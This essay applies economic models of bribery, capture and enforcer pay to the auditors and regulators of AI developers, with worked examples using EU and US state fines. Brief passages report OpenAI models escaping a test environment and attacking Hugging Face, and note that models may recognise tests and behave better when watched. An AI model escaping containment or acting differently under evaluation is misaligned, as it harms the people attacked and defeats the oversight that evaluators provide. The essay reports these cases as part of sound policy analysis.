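# Must the regulators and auditors of AI developers be immune to inducements?

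## Who enforces AI safety rules, and what could sway them

Safety rules for advanced AI require developers to take steps they might prefer to skip, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, building safeguards against misuse and keeping experimental systems contained. Public agencies, private auditors and testing organisations check whether developers comply, but many of them depend on the companies they examine for money, access to unreleased models or their staff's next jobs. Economists have studied the same problem in police officers, building inspectors and tax collectors since at least the 1970s, asking whether a rule can work when the people who enforce it might accept inducements from violators.

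Suppose a rule forbids releasing any model that gives real help with building a biological weapon unless certain safeguards work. A developer has such a model ready and expects a large gain from releasing it before its rivals release theirs, but the safeguards don't work yet. An auditor tests the model and finds the breach. Reporting it would delay the release or lead to a fine. But the auditor knows, even if nobody mentions it, that the developer decides who tests its next model and may have consulting work or better-paid jobs to offer.

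In the economic models, how well a rule is enforced depends mostly on how the state pays, monitors and assigns its auditors, rather than on the auditors' character. Some of the models imply that a sensible state would knowingly tolerate some bribery.

### Three parties and the chain between them

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three tiers. A principal wants something done, a supervisor observes parts of the work that the principal cannot see and reports on them to the principal, and an agent does the work. For AI safety rules, the principal is the public, or the legislature acting for it, and the agent is the developer. The supervisor is the enforcer, meaning anyone who checks compliance and reports or punishes violations, whether a regulator, a licensed auditor or a tester under contract.

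If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the agent, it can pay the supervisor a flat wage that does not depend on the report, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. Tirole argues that this arrangement fails badly once the supervisor and agent can exchange hidden rewards. In his example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the employer sees only that the pieces arrived. With hidden rewards, the employer learns nothing from the engineer, whatever it pays, and would do better not to hire one. Tirole calls the example extreme, and the result is weaker when the principal can observe some outcome that depends on quality. With AI, the most visible such outcome is an accident, which comes too late to be of much use.

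The flat wage has a counterpart in current practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes one reason to slant a report, but it doesn't remove hidden rewards. In Tirole's scheme, the principal hires the supervisor, whereas an AI developer often hires its own.

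Enforcing a rule takes an inspection, a report and a sanction, and an inducement can weaken any of these steps. An inducement is anything of value that someone offers an official, or threatens to take away, that gives the official a reason to report or punish less than the rule requires. An inspector can agree not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) point out in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* that this suits both sides because an inspector who never gathered the evidence cannot later demand a second payment. An auditor who did look can write a softer report, and an agency that receives a damning report can settle for a smaller penalty than the law provides.

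The government that enforcers act for also has its own interests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. A legislature in that position has a reason to write lenient rules, regardless of who enforces them. Even so, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI.

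### Who checks AI developers now

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models in the European Union. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models under what OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary agreements. US state officials also act against developers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Private evaluators also test models or safety practices, usually by agreement with the developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR, Apollo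 Research, Transluce and Goodfire as working with OpenAI, while Anthropic has brought in the consulting firm Accenture. The newest group is independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess developers. California enacted standards for them in 2026.

### What an inducement can look like

A bribe is a payment to an enforcer for not reporting a real violation, or for reporting a lesser one. Polinsky and Shavell add extortion, in which the enforcer takes money from a compliant party by threatening to report a violation that never happened, and framing, in which the enforcer files the false report. Both abuses weaken a safety rule, because a developer that risks punishment even when it complies has less to gain from complying.

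Critics of AI evaluators mostly describe implicit collusion, meaning leniency in exchange for future business, access or employment, without any agreement or payment. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind two of the state's auditor laws, says evaluators feel they must tread carefully with the companies, "because we want them to let us back in." METR has disclosed a mild version of this pressure. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR wrote that its work with non-public models and its free computing time give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, though it otherwise takes no payment from them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) identifies equity as another inducement,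 because evaluators often recruit from AI companies and former employees may hold shares that they cannot yet sell.

Tirole expected hidden rewards to take the form of favours rather than money, because money leaves evidence and a favour can pass for something else. When a defence contractor hires the civil servant who used to oversee it, the contractor can always say that it hired him for his talent. The government may see the whole exchange and still be unable to prove that it was one. No contract backs such a bargain, so it depends on repeated dealings. The developer is also well placed to enforce it, since it knows what its auditor saw and can tell at once whether the auditor kept quiet, while the public can only guess at the auditor's loyalty and needs a long record to guess well. When such leniency becomes an agency's regular conduct, so that the agency serves the industry's interests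 instead of the public's, economists call it regulatory capture.

An official can refuse a bribe and be no worse off, but resisting a threat leaves them worse off. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models pressure groups that use both, and counts smear campaigns and legal harassment as threats along with violence. In its starkest example, Colombia's FARC guerrillas demanded in 2002 that 463 mayors resign; within two months, two city mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. Nobody suggests that AI companies do anything of the kind, but smear campaigns and legal harassment don't require an armed group, and an official's superiors can also end the job. CAISI lost two directors in about three months in 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the first, Collin Burns, had to go after the White House realised he had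 previously worked for Anthropic. That isn't evidence that anyone wanted a softer test of a model, but it shows his successors that the head of the agency can lose the post for reasons unrelated to the quality of its testing.

### Lenient reports that nobody bought

A report can also be too favourable because the enforcer missed something. Dal Bó and colleagues open with a passage from John Stuart Mill that distinguishes two dangers in a governing body, that it lacks the ability to do its work and that it is influenced by interests other than the public's. Lack of ability is a serious problem in AI evaluation, and evaluators admit it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to get test results that are meaningful outside the test setting. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

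Evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the model Astra but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output, one of the three wrote, was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

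When an AI evaluator's mistakes mostly favour the developer, inducements are only one possible explanation. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which the auditors' incentives did push findings towards what management wanted. But honest mistakes in AI evaluation also tend to favour the developer, because a rushed search misses faults far more often than it invents them. This affects even an honest evaluator who has four days, and the developer sets that time limit. A company can therefore get a lenient report without inducing anybody, by limiting what the evaluator sees.

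The remedies also conflict. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would reduce the risk of influence but raise the risk of incompetence. Dal Bó and colleagues find that influence also produces the incapacity that Mill listed separately, because threats make public office less attractive and able people stop applying.

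### What "immune" could mean

Some officials would refuse any offer because of their character. This is the everyday sense of being immune to inducements, and it is the hardest to base a policy on, because nobody can observe such a character in advance and an official with a clean record may never have had a serious offer. Polinsky and Shavell do not assume it in their model, where an enforcer accepts any bribe that leaves both sides better off. Honesty also does not protect officials against threats. In an earlier model by two of the *Plata o Plomo?* economists, every politician is honest, and pressure groups influence them with threats alone.

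Other officials refuse bribes only because taking them does not pay. If the only penalty for a violation is a $10 million fine, the developer will offer at most $10 million to suppress the report, so the state can outbid it by rewarding the auditor with more than that for reporting. Polinsky and Shavell confirm that high enough rewards remove every incentive to accept a bribe, though such rewards also make false reports more tempting. Rewards for AI auditors might have to be much larger, because a report that stops a release may cost the developer far more than any fine. Higher pay also does not protect officials from threats, and may attract them. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian municipal governments, compared towns just above and just below the thresholds at which politicians' pay rises. The better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but they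 also suffered significantly more criminal attacks. The AI industry is very different from Italian organised crime, but an official who no longer responds to offers can become worth threatening even where the threats are not violent.

Officials can also be immune because their post gives them nothing a briber would want to buy. Tirole's examples are consultants who come once and leave, French civil servants who move between organisations with their job and wage secure, and anonymous referees at academic journals. The same is true of officials who apply a fixed rule to the letter, because they have no discretion to sell. But Tirole concedes that outside consultants often see less than insiders do. Likewise, an evaluator who never returns to a company will know its systems less well than one who does.

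Proposals for AI auditing rely on this last approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping auditors free from commercial and political influence through disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Most of these measures reduce what a developer can offer an auditor, and none requires anyone to judge an auditor's character.

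### What "partial enforcement" could mean

Enforcement is partial when some violations are knowingly left undeterred, or some bribes unpunished, because preventing them costs more than it saves. These two cases are easy to confuse, but an enforcer's honesty matters only in the case of bribes.

Some violations go undeterred even when enforcers are perfectly honest, because detection is expensive. In a numerical example of Polinsky and Shavell's, a violation does $1,500 of harm and the fine is $10,000, the most an offender can pay. With no corruption, the state does best by catching 11 percent of violators. The expected fine is then $1,100, so someone who stands to gain $1,200 commits the violation. Catching more people would deter this person, but the model counts the violator's gain as part of social welfare, so preventing the violation saves only $300, the harm minus the gain. Savings of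 that size, added up over everyone deterred, do not cover the cost of the extra detection.

An enforcer who finds a violation may take a bribe from the violator to keep quiet about it. In *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), an earlier version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that some of this bribery may continue even under the best policy the state can set. They do not infer that the state should ignore it. Punishing bribery can help deter the original violation even when it fails to stop the bribes, because the violator then risks a penalty on top of paying the bribe.

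## How a bribe weakens a safety rule

A violator who bribes an official still pays for the violation, but less than the legal penalty, so some deterrence remains. Polinsky and Shavell calculate how much, starting with a state that neither punishes bribery nor rewards officials for reporting.

### From the fine to the bribe

Suppose someone can gain g by breaking a rule. Officials detect violations with probability p, and an honest official then imposes a fine f. The critical gain, ĝ, is the gain above which people break the rule, so a higher ĝ means stronger deterrence. With honest officials, ĝ = pf, because people break the rule only if they gain more than the expected fine.

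A corrupt official who detects the violation can offer to keep quiet in return for a bribe. The violator would rather pay any bribe smaller than the fine f than pay the fine, and the official earns nothing by reporting, so some bribe always suits both. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the two always agree on a bribe of λf, where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the official's bargaining power. The violator then pays λf instead of f, so the critical gain falls from pf to pλf.

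The same official can also threaten innocent people with a false report. They would face the same fine, so they pay the same λf to avoid it. The chance of this happening to an innocent person is θp, where θ is the ratio of opportunities for framing to detections of real violations. The model ties the two together because a larger force of officials catches more violators and also meets more innocent people it could threaten. Breaking the rule now has an expected cost of pλf and obeying it has an expected cost of θpλf. Only the difference deters anyone:

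ĝ = (1 − θ)pλf

Real negotiations over a bribe can fail, although those in the model never do. An official who overestimates what a violator can afford may demand too much, and an AI auditor will rarely know exactly how much a release is worth to the developer.

### What corruption costs in the example

Polinsky and Shavell calculate the loss using their example of the $10,000 fine and the $1,500 harm (h). People's gains from the violation are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and detecting violators with probability p costs $10,000p² per person. With honest officials and the 11 percent detection rate, the critical gain is $1,100.

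If the officials take bribes, with λ at 0.7 and θ at 0.3, a violator who would have paid $10,000 pays $7,000, which alone lowers the critical gain to $770. Innocent people also have a 3.3 percent chance of having to pay $7,000. That expected cost of $231 lowers the critical gain further, to $539. The share of people who break the rule rises from 45 to 73 percent.

To judge the damage, Polinsky and Shavell add up the violators' gains, subtract the harm they do and subtract the cost of detection:

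Welfare = ∫ (g − h)s(g)dg − c(p), with the integral running over all gains above ĝ

Here s(g) is the density of people with gain g, and c(p) is the cost of detection. Fines and bribes cancel out because they only move money from one person to another. Welfare is −$98 per person with honest officials and −$289 with corrupt ones. The best detection rate is 11 percent in both cases, so detection costs $121 in both. The whole $191 difference therefore comes from additional violations that do more harm than good.

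With no enforcement, everyone would break the rule and welfare would be −$500, so officials who take every bribe on offer still provide slightly more than half the benefit of honest ones. But this depends heavily on the size of the bribe. If the officials settled for 10 percent of the fine instead of 70, the critical gain would be only $77, and welfare at the same detection rate would be about −$565, which is worse than having no officials.

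In the model, bribes deter violations because they are expensive for the violator. But many of the inducements an AI developer can offer are inexpensive. A developer gives up very little by letting an evaluator test its next model, even if the evaluator's future depends on that access. When a developer can obtain silence for so little, its effective λ is close to zero, and the rule loses almost all its deterrent effect.

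### When a higher fine makes up the loss

The state could restore the original deterrence by dividing the fine by (1 − θ)λ, which in the example means raising it from $10,000 to about $20,400. The higher fine would also let officials extort more from innocent people, but deterrence would still rise on balance because officials catch violators more often than they get a chance to frame the innocent.

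The state in the example cannot do this, because $10,000 is all that a violator owns. It also could not raise the fine if violators were richer. Polinsky and Shavell use an argument they credit to the economist Gary Becker: if the fine were below what violators could pay, the state could raise it, detect fewer violations and get the same deterrence for less money. A state that minimises its costs therefore sets the fine at the maximum even before it considers corruption.

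It could instead try to detect more violations. To restore a critical gain of $1,100, it would have to detect about 22 percent of violators, which would cost $504 per person instead of $121. Welfare would then be about −$481, hardly better than with no enforcement.

Outside the model, fines are often below the maximum, for instance because people dislike risk or because the law needs to keep heavier fines for worse offences. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a higher fine can then restore at least part of the deterrence lost to bribery. If bribes are half the fine, raising a $100 fine to $200 makes violators who bribe pay the intended $100. But violators who have no chance to bribe anyone pay the full $200. For large AI developers, the maximum fine usually depends on a statute rather than on the company's assets, so a legislature could raise it.

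### When corruptible officials can still deter everyone

Polinsky and Shavell's formula shows when corrupt officials could stop every violation, though they do not address that question themselves. Let G be the largest gain that anyone could make by breaking the rule. The probability of detection is at most 1, so the critical gain is at most (1 − θ)λf. If this maximum is at least G, officials who take bribes can deter everyone, provided that they detect violations with a probability of at least G divided by (1 − θ)λf. If it is less than G, some people will break the rule even when they know that an official will catch them.

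Honest officials face the same test with f in place of (1 − θ)λf. In the example, G is $2,000. If the fine were below $2,000, even honest officials could not deter everyone. Between $2,000 and about $4,080, only honest officials could. Above that, corrupt officials could too, but they would need to detect more violations. At the actual fine of $10,000, honest officials would have to detect 20 percent of violators and corrupt ones 41 percent. Deterring everyone may not be worth the expense, but the condition shows when it is possible. Honesty is necessary for deterring everyone only when the fine is larger than the biggest gain but bribery would reduce the penalty below that gain.

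### How high the fines for AI developers can go

The European Union allows by far the highest fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the current text of that article of the EU's AI Act, limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The same limit applies to a developer that refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model, so the maximum fine for keeping inspectors out is no higher than the maximum for the breach they might have found. The maximum for practices that the Act bans outright is higher, at 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times'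 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

These powers date only from 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

American state laws set much lower limits. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment reduced these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align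 More Closely with California*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets limits of $1 million and $3 million.

In all three states, the fines apply to developers that fail to publish required documents or report serious incidents, make certain false statements, or break their own published safety framework. None of the three provisions sets a fine for releasing a dangerous model in itself. Illinois also fines developers that fail to have an independent audit, up to $1 million for the first violation. A developer that operates without the disclosure statement Illinois requires must pay $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

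These sums are small beside the harm that the laws are meant to prevent. Illinois and California both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (for California, see the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). A violation that raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than a tenth of a percentage point has an expected harm greater than the highest fine for a first violation.

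### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year and has a new model ready. Its published safety framework forbids releasing the model until certain safeguards work, which will take another three months. Releasing it now would bring in $400 million more than waiting. These figures are invented, and for simplicity a euro equals a dollar.

The highest possible EU fine is $600 million. If an honest official is certain to find the breach and the Commission imposes the full fine, the developer loses $200 million by releasing early, so it waits. Any chance of detection above two in three is enough to make it wait.

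Suppose that the official takes bribes worth half the fine and that θ is 0.1. Both values are guesses, with θ low because a developer could challenge a false report in court. The bribe is $300 million, and the critical gain under certain detection is 0.9 × 0.5 × $600 million, or $270 million, so the developer releases the model and profits. At this level of gain, a developer with a turnover between about $13 billion and $30 billion would release the model only if the official were corrupt. A smaller developer would release it either way, and a larger one would wait.

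| Law | Highest fine | Largest gain an honest official can deter | Largest gain a corrupt official can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million | $270 million |
| California, per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $0.45 million |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $0.45 million |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | $1.35 million |

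The table assumes that violations are always detected and fined the maximum, so it probably overstates how strongly all four laws deter them. If the developer expected the Commission to impose a fine of $200 million, a third of the maximum, even an honest official could not stop the release.

Under the state laws, the fine is far too small to change this decision, whether or not the official is honest. California would need to find 400 separate violations in the one release for its fines to match the gain. New York's original $10 million limit would also have been too low. State fines may still matter for duties such as publishing a document on time, where the developer saves little by breaking the rule.

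A damaging report can also drive away a developer's customers or lead to lawsuits under other laws, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. Like a larger fine, these losses strengthen deterrence, but they also increase what the developer would pay to suppress the report.

### What a power to block the model changes

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission may request under *Article 93* that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101. If the developer complies, the block removes its gain from the breach, however large. An honest official who is certain to find the breach before the developer has earned anything from it can therefore deter any violation, even one worth far more than the highest fine.

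Blocking the release raises the bribe that a corrupt official can demand. If reported, the developer in the example would lose its $400 million gain and pay a $600 million fine. A bribe of half that total would be $500 million, which is more than the release is worth. Even after allowing for extortion, and assuming that a compliant developer would have as much to lose from a false report, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $450 million, so the developer waits even though the official would take a bribe.

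This result depends on the fine. If the Commission could block the model but not fine the developer, the official would take $200 million of the gain and leave the developer the other $200 million. When a corrupt official can only block a model, the two share the gain from the violation, so the developer always has something to gain by breaking the rule.

The block also deters less if it comes late or applies only in Europe, because the developer keeps what it has already earned and can still sell elsewhere. If the block removed only a quarter of the gain, the expected cost of breaking the rule would be $315 million and the developer would release the model. The block would have to remove about 72 percent of the gain to change that decision.

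European enforcement may often come late. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as ruling out enforcement during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

Even an early and complete block would not help much against cheap inducements. If the developer could buy silence for 5 percent of what it stood to lose, for example with inexpensive favours, breaking the rule would gain it $400 million at an expected cost of $45 million.

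## Pay, rewards and penalties that make an official refuse

A state that expects its officials to take bribes can give them financial reasons to refuse. It can pay salaries they would not want to lose, reward them for reporting violations, or fine both the official and the briber when it detects a bribe. These methods work even on people with no scruples, but they become harder to use as the bribe grows, and a large AI developer could afford a very large one.

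### Salaries

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them something. Aidt, in *Economic Analysis of Corruption* (2003), derives how much more. Suppose an official earns w, could earn w₀ in another job, and receives an offer of a bribe b. The state discovers the bribe with probability q, and then takes the money back and dismisses the official. An official who refuses earns w. One who accepts earns w + b if nobody finds out and w₀ otherwise, which averages (1 − q)(w + b) + qw₀. Refusing is at least as good when

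w − w₀ ≥ b(1 − q)/q

If the state discovers half of all bribes, the premium over outside pay has to equal the bribe. If it discovers one in ten, the premium has to be nine times the bribe. An official who could keep the money after being caught would need a larger premium, equal to the bribe divided by the probability of discovery.

Paying an official enough to refuse an ordinary bribe can be affordable. A building inspector who might be offered $5,000 once, with a 10 percent chance of discovery, needs a premium of $45,000, or $3,000 a year if he has 15 years left in the job. Frequent bribes can require much higher pay. *Corruption and Development* (Bardhan 1997) cites a study of irrigation in South India, where an executive engineer might pay up to 14 times his annual salary for a two-year posting. Presumably he expected to collect at least that much in bribes. Even if he had a 50 percent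 chance of losing both the job and the bribes, he would have to be paid about eight times his normal salary to stay honest.

The hypothetical AI developer that faced a $600 million EU fine would pay up to $600 million to suppress the report. Under the American state laws, where the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, it would pay no more than that to avoid the fine. The premiums below would make an official refuse such offers.

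| Bribe | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | about $560 |
| $1 million | $9 million | $1 million | about $110,000 |
| $600 million | $5.4 billion | $600 million | about $67 million |

A government could afford some of the premiums in the middle row. At a 50 percent chance of discovery, an extra $50,000 a year for 20 years would be enough to make an official refuse. But higher salaries can do this only because the fine is so small, and a fine that small does little to deter the violation.

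No government will pay the premiums in the bottom row. Suppose it paid officials a generous $200,000 a year above their outside earnings for 20 years, or $4 million in all. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, a bribe of slightly more than $4 million would be enough, and that is less than 1 percent of the fine the developer wants to avoid. To make officials refuse a bribe as large as the $600 million fine, the government would have to discover more than 99 percent of bribes. Salaries alone therefore cannot stop officials from taking bribes when the penalties they enforce are large enough to deter a big developer.

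The formula treats an official as indifferent to risk. Most people would value the first $10 million far more than the last, and many would not gamble a secure career, so real officials may resist more than the table implies. A cash payment of hundreds of millions of dollars would also be hard to hide. But the developer doesn't need to offer nearly that much, and a favour is easier to hide than cash.

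### Bonds and pensions

A salary premium also deters less near retirement, when the official has few years of it left to lose. Becker and Stigler's solution, as Aidt describes it, is a bond. When hired, the official deposits a sum equal to the temptation, receives the interest as extra salary, and gets the capital back as a pension. An official who takes a bribe and is caught loses the job and the pension. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the building inspector would deposit $45,000, receive an extra $2,250 a year and retire with a pension worth $45,000. The official can still lose the whole pension on the last day of work, and the scheme may cost the public nothing, because the official supplied the money.

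But many officials couldn't raise the deposit. A state-funded pension avoids this problem, at public expense. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the same theory to American state and local police. They also describe the pension systems as badly underfunded, and a pension can deter misconduct only if the official expects to receive it.

Fines have a similar limit. Aidt shows that if a caught official loses the bribe and pays a fine of the same size, any chance of discovery above one half is enough to deter bribery, even at ordinary wages. That would work for the $5,000 bribe, but an official who took $600 million would need another $600 million to pay the fine.

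### What happened when officials earned more

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied public hospitals in Buenos Aires during a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. They compared the prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies of uniform quality, so an unusually high price was a sign of corruption. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10 percent below their level before the crackdown.

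Higher wages made no difference to prices in the first phase, when officials could expect the most intense auditing. Once auditing fell to an intermediate level, higher wages were associated with lower prices. This is roughly what the wage formula predicts. When discovery is almost certain, officials behave even on ordinary pay, and when it is very unlikely, no realistic salary is enough to deter them. Pay matters most between those extremes, so it complements auditing but cannot replace it. However, prices are an indirect measure of corruption, since careless buyers also overpay, and buying hospital supplies is very different from judging whether an AI model is safe to release.

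Evidence from whole countries also suggests that higher pay reduces corruption, but it is harder to interpret. Aidt cites a cross-country study by Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) in which higher public-sector pay, relative to other pay, reduced corruption. Bardhan credits Singapore and Hong Kong with great success in using high pay for this purpose, an idea that dates back at least to China's Ch'ing dynasty, when district magistrates received an allowance whose name meant "money to nourish honesty". But Hong Kong also had an independent anti-corruption body that reported directly to the governor, so it is unclear from its record how much the pay contributed.

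### When the premium comes from the wrong party

A high salary protects the public only if the public, or someone acting for it, can take the salary away. An auditor whom the developer hires and can dismiss has a reason to please the developer, and higher fees strengthen that reason.

*Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994) models this problem in company auditing. A manager always wants a project to continue, even when shareholders would do better to close it, and an auditor may discover that the manager's report is too optimistic. If the manager and auditor could make an enforceable secret deal, shareholders should tie the auditor's pay to what she reports. In Acemoglu's second model they cannot make such a deal, but the auditor earns more from this client than she would elsewhere and wants to be hired again. She may then conceal bad news without being offered a bribe.

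In Acemoglu's model, a bonus for reporting bad news can backfire because it makes the client more valuable to the auditor. He finds that a flat fee with the threat of a lawsuit works better because the threat makes the position less attractive. He considers this closer to how the law treats auditors in practice. Shareholders in the model can sue if the project fails soon after a favourable report. The equivalent for AI would be a lawsuit after an accident, but the accident might be years away or cause more damage than any auditor could pay for.

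### Rewards for reporting

The state pays a salary premium every year, whether or not anyone offers a bribe, but it pays a reward only when the official reports a violation. It can take the reward money from the fine. Polinsky and Shavell work out how large the reward has to be.

A violator whom an official has caught can accept the fine f or offer a bribe b. The state discovers the bribe with probability q. It then reverses the payment and fines the violator f_V and the official f_E for bribery, and the violator pays f_V in place of the original fine. The violator prefers the bribe if

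(1 − q)b + qf_V < f

The official would get a reward r for reporting, and prefers the bribe if

(1 − q)b − qf_E > r

Some bribe satisfies both conditions only if r + qf_E is less than f − qf_V. Bribery therefore stops when

r ≥ f − q(f_V + f_E)

The reward and the expected fines for bribery must together at least equal the fine that the violator wants to avoid. If all the fines are $10,000 and the state discovers 10 percent of bribes, the reward must be at least $8,000. With no reward, the state would have to discover half of all bribes.

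Suppose the developer with the $600 million fine would also be fined $600 million for bribery, and the auditor can pay at most $2 million. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the reward would have to be about $540 million. The state could pay this out of the fine, but it is hard to imagine a legislature approving it.

The formula contains only the sum of the two bribery fines, so which party pays makes no difference to stopping bribes. This is useful for AI because the developer has the money to pay a large fine. If the fine for bribing an auditor were $6 billion, a 10 percent chance of discovery would remove any gain from a bribe, even without a reward. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that fines for bribery should be as high as the parties can pay, for the same reason that the original fine should be.

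But a high fine for bribery does almost nothing when q is close to zero, as it is for a favour that nobody can prove was a payment. The reward would then have to match whatever the developer could offer, which for favours may be much less than $600 million. If the most a developer can offer an evaluator is future business worth $5 million to the evaluator, a $5 million reward for an adverse report is enough, as long as the developer cannot add money.

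### Why high rewards produce false reports

A reward for reporting violations also rewards reports of violations that never happened. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the state discovers a false report with probability q_F, takes back the reward and fines the official f_F. Framing an innocent person pays when

r > q_F f_F/(1 − q_F)

An official who can make this threat can also demand money for not carrying it out. A larger reward makes the official demand more, because taking the payment means giving up the reward. This weakens deterrence further.

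If the hypothetical auditor could receive a reward of $540 million and faced a fine of at most $2 million for framing, the state would have to discover more than 99.6 percent of false reports to make framing unprofitable. This might be feasible for some AI tests, because another team can repeat the test on the same model. It would be much harder where the finding depends on judgement, such as whether a company took adequate precautions.

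Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that the state should not punish extortion. If extortion becomes too risky, an official who can profitably frame an innocent person will do that instead, and the victim will pay the full fine rather than a smaller bribe. They acknowledge that punishing extortion can help if officials have to work to create opportunities for framing, or if some officials are bluffing and would never file the false report.

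Generous rewards can also lead to too much enforcement. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) examine a more radical proposal by Becker and Stigler, in which private enforcers would catch violators and keep the whole fine. This leaves no room for a bribe, since an enforcer would not accept less than the fine and a violator would not pay more. Landes and Posner object that competing enforcers would catch too many people. The state sets a fine far above the harm so that it can deter violations while catching few violators, but a high fine gives enforcers who keep it a reason to catch more.

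In Polinsky and Shavell's example, if enforcers kept the $10,000 fines and more of them joined the business until their costs used up the revenue, they would catch about 17 percent of violators instead of the best rate of 11 percent. Welfare would be about −$222 per person, compared with −$98 under honest public officials and −$289 under officials who take bribes unchecked.

A profit-seeking enforcer with no competitors may instead avoid strong deterrence because it reduces revenue, an argument of Polinsky's that the paper *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops. In the paper's example, the enforcer would earn most by catching only about 8 percent of violators. An AI auditor whose income came from rewards would likewise have little incentive to make developers safer.

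According to Landes and Posner, England relied on bounties and shared fines for centuries and gradually abandoned them in the nineteenth. Lemos and Minzner note in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014) that public enforcers today receive salaries rather than a percentage of what they recover. Polinsky and Shavell give further reasons for caution with rewards, such as officials neglecting work that earns them no personal credit. The idea of rewarding officials survives in narrower forms. The Cato Institute has published a proposal for incentive pay for bank examiners, and Bardhan reports that bonuses for tax officers have often come with significant improvements in compliance.

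### The best policy in two examples

Low rewards leave room for bribes, and high ones encourage false reports. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that welfare is highest when the reward is either just low enough to prevent false reports or just high enough to prevent bribery.

Their first example uses the same figures as the case without controls, including λ = 0.7 and θ = 0.3. Officials can pay fines of up to $10,000. Detecting bribes with probability q costs $1,000q² per person, and the same formula applies to detecting false reports.

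The best reward is then only $638. At that reward, framing is unprofitable because the state discovers 6 percent of false reports. The state also discovers 10 percent of bribes. Stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000, so violators whom officials catch still bribe them, paying $7,546 each. But violators now also risk a $10,000 fine for bribery. That risk, the end of extortion and a rise in the detection rate from 11 to 12 percent together raise the critical gain from $539 to $935. Welfare improves from −$289 to −$175.

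In this example, the reward and the penalties for bribery and framing together recover about 60 percent of the welfare lost to corruption, even though every violator an official catches still pays a bribe.

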